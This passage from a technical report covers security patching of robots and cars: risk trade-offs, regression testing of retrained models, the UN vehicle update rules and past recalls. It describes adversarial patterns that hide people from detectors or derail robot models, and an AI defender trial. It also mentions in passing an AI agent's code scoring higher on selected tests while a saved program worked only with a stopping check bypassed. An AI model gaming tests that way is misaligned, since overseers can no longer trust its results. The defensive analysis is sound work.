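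A compensating measure is itself a change and can do harm. If the delivery robot had a handheld stop button that worked over Bluetooth, switching off Bluetooth would remove a safety function. Isolating the Wi-Fi can also cut the robots off from the update server, so somebody would have to bring the patch to each one. IEC requires the security manager to approve compensating measures. For a robot that moves among people, the safety manager should approve them too and set a date for reviewing them, because a temporary speed limit can easily stay in place for a year.

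#### When stopping is unsafe

IEC's specification lists three possible responses to a critical attack: carry on for a short time, isolate the system, or shut it down in a safe state. A virus on an operator's workstation may require only isolation, while a failed safety controller may require immediate shutdown. The organisation has to choose its response in advance.

Shutting down is not always the safest choice. A humanoid can fall on someone when it loses power, and a powered exoskeleton that stops on a staircase could make its wearer fall. Even the delivery robot can create a hazard by stopping in a lift doorway or across an escape route during a fire. If there is no immediate danger of a collision, it should travel slowly to a parking bay and switch off there. The emergency stop must remain available throughout. If the attacker controls the steering, stopping immediately is usually better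 than continuing to the bay.

### The Robot Immune System trial

A manufacturer can also install software that detects and blocks intruders. Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company, calls its version the Robot Immune System. It combines a firewall, logging and other conventional defences with an AI agent that runs continuously and responds to attacks. The EU has contributed about €2.5 million to its development, according to the European Innovation Council's *Alias Robotics*.

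Mayoral-Vilches reports a trial in which an AI attacker tried to complete a set of objectives on two robots, first without the defender and then with it. The share of objectives the attacker completed fell from 79% to 14% on a Unitree G1 humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a Hookii robotic lawn mower. The attacker never gained control of a safety-critical function on a protected robot. The defender detected the intrusion within 8 seconds on the humanoid, which kept working, and within 12 seconds on the mower, which stopped.

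The reductions are large, but the product's maker ran the trial, and the paper gives neither the number of attempts nor the false-alarm rate. It also describes the timings as illustrative. In other experiments that Mayoral-Vilches cites, attackers facing AI defenders succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, so 14% may not be typical. Detection within 8 seconds is too slow to replace a safety function, because the delivery robot can travel 12 metres in that time.

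The defender is new software on the robot, so it needs its own impact analysis. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that an attacker could target it. The defender also acts without waiting for an engineer. In the trial, it replaced encryption keys on the humanoid and closed a service on the mower, and either action could interrupt something that a safety function needs. If the defender stops the robot in response to false alarms, an attacker can halt the fleet by triggering false alarms.

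On the delivery robot, the defender could run in its own partition with a short list of permitted actions, such as switching off Bluetooth or silencing the "nobody nearby" message. Engineers could then assess each action once, before an attack. With those limits, the defender could be a useful compensating measure, but its trial results don't justify waiting longer for the patch.

### Weighing delay against testing

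Under IEC 62443, deciding whether to apply a patch is part of risk management. *Security Issues and Software Updates Management in the Industrial Internet of Things* explains that an organisation may delay or reject a patch if applying it would cost more than the risk it removes. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this trade-off.

Suppose a successful attack and a harmful defect in the patch would do equal damage. The chance of an attack is 0.002 per day until the manufacturer installs the patch. An untested patch has a 0.05 chance of containing a harmful defect. Ten days of testing reduce that to 0.005, and ninety days reduce it to 0.001. The total risk is then

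risk = (chance of attack per day × days of testing) + chance of a harmful defect.

Testing for ten days gives a total risk of 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025, half the risk of releasing the patch untested. Testing for ninety days gives 0.18 + 0.001 = 0.181, more than seven times the ten-day risk, because the extra eighty days add 0.16 of attack risk and remove only 0.004 of defect risk.

Now suppose the manufacturer isolates the robots on the first day. The table shows the total risk if isolation reduces the daily chance of attack to 0.0001, and if it prevents attacks completely.

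| Testing | Robots connected | Robots mostly isolated | Robots fully isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 days | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 90 days | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With most attacks blocked, ten days is still the best of the three choices, but ninety days is no longer much worse. Ninety days becomes the best choice only if the daily chance of attack falls below 0.00005, a fortieth of the original figure. Isolation reduces the ten-day risk by 0.019, which is more than further testing could, since even a perfect test would remove only the remaining 0.005.

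The preference for ten days over ninety doesn't depend much on assuming that a bad patch and an attack do equal damage. On connected robots, ninety days would be better only if a bad patch did more than 40 times as much damage as an attack. A bad patch could conceivably do that much because it can reach the whole fleet at once, but a manufacturer can limit the damage by updating a few robots first. Releasing the patch untested would be best if a bad patch did less than about 44% as much damage as an attack, or if the damage were equal but the chance of attack rose above 0.0045 per day. If attackers are already using the flaw, however, parking the robots is usually better than either option.

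The model makes simplifications that could change the decision. It counts no harm from isolation, although people may strain their backs or trip while doing the robots' work. It also assumes that every robot receives the patch as soon as testing ends. If installation takes another 20 days, the robots are exposed for 30 days and the total rises from 0.025 to 0.065. Finally, it assumes a constant daily chance of attack, but in Google's figures the daily rate of first attacks was about 70% lower over the rest of the month than in the week after the patch. Protection in the first few days therefore matters more than the model implies.

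The inputs are even harder to obtain. Nobody has published enough data on attacks against robots to estimate the daily chance of an attack on one model in one building, so a manufacturer should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. The defect figures also assume that more days of testing find more defects. That is reasonable for the Bluetooth service, because engineers know what the program should do with each message. But a robot with the retrained detector could drive along the same corridors for ninety days and may never encounter a person the detector would miss.

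## Retesting a learned component after a change

The engineers have to retrain the delivery robot's person detector to stop the printed pattern from hiding people. The weakness comes from many parameters acting together, so they can't find and correct a single faulty one. The same parameters help the detector recognise people in wheelchairs, in dark coats or half hidden by a door, so retraining can also affect whether it recognises them. Engineers can't trace these effects in detail, which is why Morikawa and Matsubara want the whole system validated again.

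*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a narrower repair that removes only what causes one recurring fault in a robot's model. Engineers would still have to test whether the repair had affected anything else.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old detector gets 99.0% of 10,000 test images right and the retrained one gets 99.2%. Errors fall from 100 to 80. If 0.5% of the images are negative flips, the retrained detector makes 50 new errors and corrects 70 old ones. Those 50 could include every image of a person on crutches, and a manufacturer that compared only overall accuracy wouldn't notice.

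In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same photographs, changing only the random starting values. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Assuming half of the differences went each way, switching versions would introduce new errors, called negative flips, on 5.2% of the images with no gain in accuracy. According to *ELODI* (2022), some negative flips are high-confidence mistakes, so ignoring the model's less confident answers would not catch them all.

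Yan and colleagues reduced the flips with a method called focal distillation. It adds a penalty to the training whenever the new model's scores for an image differ from the old model's:

penalty = (α + β × c) × ½ × (distance between the two sets of scores)²

Here c is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't, and the engineers choose the weights α and β. The penalty for departing from the old model is therefore largest where the old model was right. In a test with a smaller network, this method lowered the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged, at about 30%. Replacing each version with a group of networks and averaging their answers lowered the flip rate to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. *ELODI* trains a single network to imitate such a group, to get the same benefit.

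These rates come from sorting photographs into many categories, which is harder than finding people in a corridor, so the detector should have fewer flips. But even the best result is 17 flips per 1,000 images, and none of these methods guarantees that the flips won't include images of a particular group of people.

### Side effects of security retraining

Engineers usually fix a model's vulnerability to manipulated inputs with adversarial training, in which they generate inputs that fool the model and train it to answer them correctly. This can cause another kind of flip, in which an attack that failed against the old model works against the new one.

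*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) measured this with seven published image classifiers trained to resist small changes to pixels. When a more resistant classifier replaced a less resistant one, about 2% to 6% of the test images became vulnerable. The delivery robot's manufacturer should therefore repeat its earlier attack tests on the retrained detector, as well as run the test with the new pattern.

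Focal distillation can make a model much more vulnerable to attack. In one of the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues examined, it cut ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12%, but the share of images on which an attack succeeded rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A manufacturer that used it to limit the side effects of a security fix could undo the fix. Angioni and colleagues' own method applies the penalty to manipulated images during adversarial training. In the same update, it held successful attacks at 40.45% and ordinary flips at 2.27%, but reduced newly vulnerable images only from 5.25% to 4.85%.

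#### A repair for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested a security repair on three of them. The attacker makes the robot fail at its task by placing a specially computed pattern in the camera's view. For the repair, the researchers trained the image-processing part of the model on such patterns for 50,000 steps, using two sets of tasks. They then calculated how much each parameter had changed, combined the changes from the two sets, and added the result to models for other tasks without retraining them.

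The table gives success rates in simulation before and after the repair, on two sets of tasks that the researchers had not used to compute the repair.

| Model and tasks | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% → 97.2% | 22.2% → 95.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% → 92.4% | 10.0% → 79.4% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% → 74.4% | 0.0% → 59.2% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% → 52.2% | 0.0% → 27.4% |
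| π0, Goal | 93.8% → 92.8% | 49.6% → 89.8% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% → 75.8% | 32.8% → 71.4% |

The protection is large, and performance in normal operation drops by between zero and 5.2 percentage points. These figures are averages, so up to 2.8% of the runs in the first row could be negative flips even though its 97.2% is unchanged.

The protection was also narrow. Against another kind of attack, the repaired OpenVLA succeeded in only 2.0% of the Goal runs, and retraining it directly on those tasks gave 2.8%. Starting from a different training method raised the figure to 71.8%. When the researchers recomputed the pattern to defeat the repaired OpenVLA-OFT, the model's success rate on the Long tasks fell from 79.4% to 46.6%. An attacker who obtains the patched model could do the same, so repairs should be tested against new attacks designed to defeat them.

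On a real robot arm, the repair raised average success under a printed pattern from 20.3% to 45.8%, over four tasks with 100 trials each. The original model's success rate without the pattern was 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the repaired model's success rate on the real arm without the pattern, which a manufacturer would need to judge the repair's side effects.

Other kinds of retraining also damage earlier abilities. In *AnyCamVLA* (2026), training a model for new camera positions steadily lowered its success with the original position. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a way to reduce such losses by combining the parameters from before and after retraining. The merged models often recovered from mistakes that the retrained models could not, but they sometimes got stuck repeating the same attempt, which would be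 a new fault to test for in a corridor robot.

### Changes without retraining

A model's behavior can also change without retraining. A security fix to the software library that runs the model, or to the chip's driver, can change how the computer rounds numbers or how long the model takes to run. Engineers may also compress a model to fit a shorter time slot or a smaller memory, usually by storing its numbers with fewer bits.

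According to the survey *Physical AI*, OpenVLA's developers compared its original 16-bit version with two compressed ones on a real robot. The 4-bit version succeeded in 71.9% of runs, about the same as the original's 71.3%, but the 8-bit version succeeded in only 58.1%. The developers attributed the drop to slower calculation, which changed the timing between what the robot saw and what it did. With 80 runs per version, part of the gap could be chance. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that a driver patch that changed this timing could make a robot less safe even if the network's outputs stayed the same.

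*VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested compression in 94,574 simulated runs of four vision-language-action models. Storing OpenVLA-OFT's parameters with 8 bits made almost no difference. Also rounding the values passed between its layers to 8 bits reduced success on one set of tasks from 97.5% to 2.5%. Leaving a single layer at its original precision restored it to 97.5%. That layer has 28,672 of the model's more than seven billion parameters, so the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect.

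Testing changes one at a time can also miss failures that appear only when the changes are combined. In the model π0.5, 4-bit rounding of two groups of layers lowered the success rate by 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points when each group was rounded separately, but by 97.5 points when both were rounded together. Xu and colleagues removed this failure by tuning the rounding on two recorded runs. The same procedure lowered the success rate of another model, π0, from 61.0% to 10.5%. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a compression method that worked on one model will work on another.

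Success rates can miss changes that matter when a robot works near people. *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* (2026) found that compression lowered success by at most 1.8% but made the robot's motion less smooth. In *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), compressed models moved more smoothly on three sets of tasks, but their jerk, a measure of abrupt motion, nearly doubled on a fourth. Engineers therefore have to measure motion and timing for each version.

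### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose the retrained detector has a probability p of missing a person in one trial. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the manufacturer needs enough trials that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

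Showing that a component misses less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Most tests in the robot studies above had 50 to 500 runs per condition, and even 500 runs without a failure would only show a failure rate below 0.6%. Small samples also make versions hard to compare. The differences may well be due to chance in *vla.cpp* (2026), where a model succeeded in 196 of 200 runs before compression, 190 after one kind of 4-bit compression, and 195 when the developers compressed its vision part as well.

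The same calculation applies to operating hours. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the SIL 2 limit for a safety function that operates continuously, the manufacturer needs about three million failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day would need 150 days to accumulate them. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 days.

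The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. A robot that passes the same receptionist 1,000 times hasn't completed 1,000 separate tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious calculations for such cases.
- The trials match real use. Hours in empty corridors at night say little about the morning rush.
- Somebody notices every failure. If the detector misses a person who then steps back into the doorway, there may be no record of it.
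- The software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

The last assumption causes most of the problems for security patches. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every three months and restarts the count each time, the count never reaches 150 days. The 95% is also not the probability that the detector is good enough, which would depend on what the manufacturer knew about it before the test.

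### What can shorten the testing

#### Evidence from the old version

Bayesian statistics can include that earlier knowledge. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how to do this cautiously for self-driving cars. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the least favourable case consistent with those beliefs.

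The ordinary method requires a car to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A cautious method also takes into account how confident the assessor already is that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. It requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

For a new version, the assessor must also state how confident they are that it is no worse than the old one. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formulas to the delivery robot. It assumes the old detector has run for 750,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and that the manufacturer was 90% confident from the start that this detector was 100 times better than the limit.

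| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Failure-free hours it needs | Days for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0 |
| 99% | About 210,000 | 10 |
| 80% | About 1.9 million | 95 |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds ten days of testing. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many hours as the old one did, because the strong initial confidence in the old version carries over only in part. The method is sound, but the result depends on the confidence level in the first column. A retrained detector can have a better average and still fail on cases the old one got right (negative flips), so a better average doesn't justify 99% confidence, and the manufacturer needs other evidence that the detector is no worse.

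#### Tests aimed at the change

Engineers can concentrate on the cases that the change is most likely to have affected. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) has a useful rule for choosing them. Its AI agent, which repeatedly revises a robot's control code, must test the failure it is trying to fix, related cases, and earlier successes that the fix might affect. One example shows why the third group matters. The robot's code had scored higher on the selected tests, but a saved program for handling a coffee mug worked only when the researchers bypassed a stopping check in that code.

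For the detector, the first group consists of people wearing the printed pattern, and the second includes people with other patterns, posters and patterned bags. The third group is the hardest to choose, because the engineers don't know which earlier successes retraining has put at risk. They can partly solve this by searching automatically for images on which the old and new versions disagree, which *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) calls regression fuzzing.

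*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) measures how much such tests can miss, though for software agents rather than robots. The system builds its tests from an agent's past successes. It missed 11% of 300 harmful updates and rejected 8% of 300 harmless or useful ones. Targeted tests are therefore good at stopping a bad version early, but passing them doesn't establish a failure rate, because the cases aren't a random sample of real use.

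#### Simulation

A simulator can run millions of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage with people. Zhao and colleagues let failure-free simulation raise the assessor's initial confidence, which shortens the road test. The shorter test is justified only if the simulator reproduces the conditions in which the detector fails, such as glare on a glass door or a motion-blurred arm.

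Updating a simulator can also change a test. Xu and colleagues found that a new version of the physics software MuJoCo changed how objects settled in a stored starting position, so repeating the test no longer reproduced the same conditions. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related fault in which the order of the starting positions depends on when the model finishes each run. Two versions of the model can then get different tests without anybody noticing. The paper provides a program that checks the logs for this fault.

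Imperfect repeatability also limits what a retest can show. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) ran seven published models 2,000 times each and came within 1.9 percentage points of the published success rates for all but one, which had a different training budget. That is good agreement for research, but 1.9 points is 19 runs in 1,000, far too coarse to show that a retrained detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by running the old and new versions themselves from identical starting positions and comparing the results case by case.

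#### Running the new version silently

The manufacturer can also run the new detector on real camera images without the robot acting on its output, so nobody is exposed to the detector's mistakes. This resembles the quarantine stage in Mugarza Inchausti's Cetratus, but it can last for weeks and cover the whole fleet.

The comparison is useful because of a simple inequality:

chance that the new version fails ≤ chance that the old one fails + chance of a negative flip.

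If the manufacturer already has good evidence about the old detector, it only has to show that flips, images the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, are rare. Staff only have to label the images on which the two versions disagree, because flips can't occur anywhere else. The old evidence has to cover mistakes that both versions make.

The 3/p rule still applies to the flips. In a week, 1,000 robots collect 140,000 hours, and if those hours contain no dangerous flip, the manufacturer can claim a rate of less than one dangerous flip per 47,000 hours or so. Reaching one per million hours would take 150 days. If the manufacturer kept recordings from earlier months, they can shorten this, because a data centre can process them much faster than the robots made them. The recordings have to be representative, and those of people at work raise privacy questions.

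On the delivery robot, the detector already takes 70 milliseconds of its 80-millisecond time slot, so a second copy wouldn't fit. But while the robots are limited to 0.6 metres per second because of the printed pattern, they don't use the old detector's output, so the new version can run in its slot. The manufacturer can run the old one on the recorded images later. The laser scanner can help find people the new detector misses. If someone enters the scanner's zone when the new detector has reported nobody nearby, staff should look at the images.

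Silent running is less informative for a model that controls the robot's movements, because the model's actions would have changed what the camera saw next. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) describes how errors build up in a compressed model. A 2-bit model acts slightly differently from the original, reaches a situation it has not met before, makes a larger error there and drifts further away. In one example, the original opened a drawer, while the compressed version reached for the wrong drawer and stalled. A silent comparison would show the first small difference but not what followed. A model that controls movement therefore has to operate a robot, or a realistic simulation of one, during at least part of the test.

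#### Formal comparison

Software can sometimes prove that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a defined range, including inputs that were never tested. If that amount is smaller than the old detector's safe margin for an image in that range, the new detector gives the same answer.

The method suits small differences, such as those from a new rounding rule in a library. The calculation gets harder as the networks grow, and the limits it can prove get looser as the two versions diverge, so a retrained detector is a poor candidate. Engineers also have to define the range of inputs mathematically. They can do that for "this image with every pixel up to 2% brighter or darker", but not for "any person who might step out of a doorway", which still needs tests.

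### Relying less on the detector

None of these shortcuts can show within a week that the retrained detector has at most one dangerous failure per million hours, unless the manufacturer already has a very large set of recordings or strong reasons to think the new version is no worse than the old one. Making the safety case depend less on the detector can save more time than any of these shortcuts.

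Suppose the manufacturer adds a certified sensor that covers the space above the scanner's beam and detects 99 of every 100 people the detector misses. The detector then only has to stay below one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which the fleet can collect in a day and a half of silent running. This figure assumes the two devices fail independently. If a glass door causes both to miss people, the second sensor adds little protection there, and the engineers have to test the two together.

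The manufacturer has to fit such a sensor before the flaw appears, because nobody can install 1,000 of them in a week. Robots without one can stay at 0.6 metres per second near doorways while the hours accumulate, and return to full speed in open corridors if the safety case shows they are safe there without the detector.

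## Cars: approving the manufacturer's update process

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, regulators audit how a carmaker finds flaws and prepares updates. The company can then release tested updates on its own, unless an update affects something the regulators have approved.

In these countries a government authority must approve a car model before it goes on sale, which is called type approval. Brakes, steering and many other systems each have their own UN regulation, and a testing organisation called a technical service checks the car against it. Regulation 155 added cybersecurity to the list and Regulation 156 added software updates. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the EU has applied the cybersecurity rules to new models since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024.

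### The two certificates

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers both regulations. Under its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks. The carmaker has to show how it identifies and rates risks, tests its vehicles, manages suppliers and watches for new flaws. These duties continue until the last car of a model is off the road.

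The certificate is valid for at most three years. At least once a year, the carmaker must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the carmaker's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to deal with flaws that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe" and, like the Cyber Resilience Act, doesn't specify a number of days.

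The carmaker then applies for approval of each model. The authority or its technical service checks the risk assessment and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high.

Regulation 156 has a similar structure. The original version, which Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces, took effect in January 2021 and requires a three-year certificate for the software update management system. Existing approvals remain valid when this certificate expires, but when the cybersecurity certificate expires, the authority treats the approval of every model that relied on it as modified, and can withdraw that approval if the conditions are no longer met.

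### Which updates need the authority's agreement

Before releasing an update, the carmaker identifies the cars that should receive it, checks that their last known hardware and software are compatible, and looks for other systems that depend on the updated one. It then has to answer these questions and record the answers:

- Does the update affect any type-approved system, or change a parameter that the authority used to approve it?
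- Does it add, alter or enable a function that was absent or switched off at approval, or disable one that the law defines?
- Would the approval documents need changing, or do the old test results no longer cover the car?
- Does it affect anything else the car needs for safe operation?

If an update does not affect the car's approvals, the carmaker can release it after its own verification and validation. Otherwise, the carmaker notifies the approval authority, which can accept that the car still complies or ask for a further test report. The authority records an accepted change as an extension of the existing approval, so the carmaker rarely has to apply for a new one.

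The scheme is fast because the carmaker answers the questions itself. This is also its weak point, because the authority never sees an update if the carmaker wrongly answers "no". The main safeguard is that the carmaker must document every update's purpose, the systems affected, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the tests succeeded. The authority can ask for these records and can check at any time whether the carmaker still follows its process.

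#### The software identification number

The regulation links software to approvals through the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. The software for a car's approved steering, for example, has an R79SWIN, because steering falls under Regulation 79. A register lists every software version covered by each number, with hashes or similar codes for checking the files. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port to see which approved state the car should be in.

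The testing company UL advises giving each software version its own number, but Regulation 156 requires a new number only when a change leads to an extension or a new approval. A small security fix can therefore add a new version and hash to the register without changing the number, so an inspector who reads only the number can't tell whether the car has the fix.

The UN forum for vehicle rules has since adopted a revised version, the 01 series of amendments. A carmaker that wants to update cars already on the road will need a number for every approval it assesses during updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a summary of a working paper. Regulators are also adapting the approvals, which they designed for cars about to go on sale. A May 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would allow separate approvals for software in new and registered cars, without unnecessary repeat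 tests.

#### Conditions for installation

Installing an update can be dangerous even if the updated software is safe. For updates sent over the air, Regulation 156 requires that the car can return to its previous software or enter a safe state if installation fails. The car must have enough power for both the update and a possible recovery. If installing while driving could be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during the update.

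The carmaker must also be able to tell the user before an update what it is for, how long it should take and which functions, if any, will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it succeeded. If an update requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can proceed only with a qualified person present or in control. The same rule would suit the delivery robot, whose person detector could lose accuracy if a camera driver update shifted the camera's calibration.

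### How the engineering standards support the audit

UN regulations specify what a carmaker must be able to do, but contain little engineering detail. The Vehicle Certification Agency matches Regulation 155 closely with ISO/SAE 21434 and names ISO 24089 as the nearest standard to Regulation 156. Following these standards is a practical way to prepare, but it isn't compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarises guidance on Regulation 156 that refers to ISO 24089, but the guidance is not mandatory. Auditors read documents and interview staff.

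ISO 24089, published in 2023, covers the organisation, the update servers, the vehicle's ability to receive updates, how an update package is assembled, and the campaign that delivers it to a chosen group of cars. ISO/SAE 21434 applies earlier, when engineers decide whether a flaw needs a fix.

The results of both affect the safety case that the carmaker maintains under ISO 26262. Suppose the safety case assumes that only the steering computer can send steering commands, and a security analysis finds that an attacker can send them through the car's modem. The safety case then no longer holds for any car with the flaw. Engineers fix the modem, carry out the impact analysis that ISO 26262 requires, and add the results to the safety case. The update campaign records kept under ISO 24089 then show which cars have the fix. The carmaker needs to protect the remaining cars another way, such as by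 blocking the modem's connection at the mobile network.

### A security fix and a new driving model

A car might receive two updates. One adds a missing length check to the modem's software, much like the delivery robot's Bluetooth fix. The other replaces the neural network in a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs such systems and has its own sections on identifying their software and monitoring the systems in use.

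| Step | Length check in the modem | New driving model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the problem | Attack path and possible injury, under ISO/SAE 21434 | The same, if the model has a security flaw |
| Study the effect on safety | Show that the modem can't disturb braking or steering | Test the model again, because it controls the car |
| Compare with the approvals | Usually no change to approved driving functions | An approved function changes, and old test results may not cover it |
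| Ask the authority | Only if the fix changes approved characteristics or security documents | Yes, unless the carmaker can show that the approval still covers the model |
| Release | New entry in the software register | New identification number if the authority extends the approval |

The carmaker may have to notify the authority of the modem fix. Regulation 155 requires notification of any modification that affects the model's "technical performance with respect to cybersecurity" or the required documents. Read literally, the clause could cover every security patch, since a patch is meant to make the car harder to attack. The case for notification is strong for a new encryption scheme but weak for a length check that restores the documented design. The clause sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so a carmaker should agree with the authority on which borderline cases require notification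 before it has an urgent flaw to fix.

It is hard to tell whether the old test results still apply to an updated driving model. An update can improve average accuracy and still cause negative flips, where the new model fails cases the old one got right. The carmaker therefore needs most of the retesting evidence before it can decide whether to ask the authority.

Regulation 156 also requires an assessment when an update disables a function that the law defines, so switching the assistance system off until the new model is ready would not avoid the problem. The carmaker would do better to design and assess a switch-off in advance, as the delivery robot's manufacturer can with its slow mode.

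### What the rules on automated driving add

In June 2026 the UN forum approved rules for cars that drive themselves. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described them as the first global regulations of their kind. One of them, Regulation 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

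Regulation 185 relies more on a safety management system, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This suits software that changes often, because the carmaker can add evidence to the safety case and monitor the new version on the road. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the framework as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156, so a carmaker changing its driving software would still start with the questions about type approval.

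The working group has not yet agreed how large a change must be before it needs a new assessment. In spring 2026 it put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Until it agrees on a threshold, two authorities could reasonably treat the same retrained model differently.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that carmakers have an audited management system for AI, covering training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One aim, according to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is to avoid repeating the approval when a model is updated. The proposal extends the approach of Regulation 156 to learned components, but an audit can only establish that a company tests its models properly, not that a particular new model still recognises people on crutches. The proposal would be convincing if each update also had to keep measured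 new errors below a set limit.

The same month, Japan raised the harder case of end-to-end systems, which some developers use to handle the whole driving task, from perception to decisions, with a single AI model. Japan's paper lists difficulties in seeing how the model makes decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. The lack of internal boundaries also makes updates harder to assess. A carmaker that updates a separate pedestrian detector can at least show that its braking software is unchanged, but retraining an end-to-end model may affect everything it does. Japan proposes identifying the issues before considering amendments, so specific rules will probably take some time.

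### How long past repairs took

The best-documented repairs come from the United States, where carmakers have to file public recall reports. These repairs give an idea of how fast companies can act, but not of whether the UN audits make them faster, because the United States doesn't require those audits.

#### The Jeep recall of 2015

On 21 July 2015 the magazine Wired reported that the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They had been sharing their findings with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for about nine months. The company had released a patch on 16 July, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or have a dealer install it.

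Within two days of the article's publication, the mobile network had blocked the connection that the attack used. A day later, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and arranged to send owners USB sticks with the software update. The network block needed no change to the cars, so it protected them while the updates were being installed, which took longer. Eleven years later, Unitree made its repairs in a similar order, fixing the cloud service first and then the robots' firmware.

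#### Waymo's repair of its driving software

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo developed and tested a correction, began installing it on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished updating the fleet on 12 January, after 32 days. It issued the formal recall, which covered 444 vehicles, in February.

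This case is the closest to the delivery robot's, because Waymo runs its own fleet and the fault was in how the software interpreted the car's surroundings. The repair took longer than the one-week target, even though Waymo has a large engineering staff and its own simulator.

Sending updates wirelessly does little to shorten disputes over whether a repair is needed. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after crashes with parked emergency vehicles. Twenty-eight months later, in December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, and it began sending the update almost immediately. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate.

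#### A Tesla update that caused false braking

Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta software to a limited group of owners on 23 October 2021. Some cars then gave false collision warnings or braked suddenly for no reason, which could have caused a rear-end crash. According to Tesla's recall report, two chips in the car's computer could lose contact with each other, which made the neural networks run irregularly and misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles.

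Tesla withdrew the version within a day, switched off the affected functions in some cars, and released a corrected version about two days after the original. By 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault was a regression in timing, which accuracy tests on recorded images can miss. Tesla limited the harm by releasing the update to a small group first and rolling back to older software. If each car had needed a workshop visit, the faulty version could have stayed on the road for weeks.

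### Confidential evidence, American law and small fleets

A buyer can learn that a car has type approval but usually can't see the evidence for it. Under UNECE's Regulation 155, authorities must treat a manufacturer's protected know-how as confidential. They share approvals and supporting documents with one another through a secure database within 14 days, so one authority can check another's work. Publishing everything would be unwise because some of those documents would help attackers, but authorities could publish the number of flaws, the median time to repair and the share of cars updated without revealing how to attack the cars. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether an audited process produces patches in days or months.

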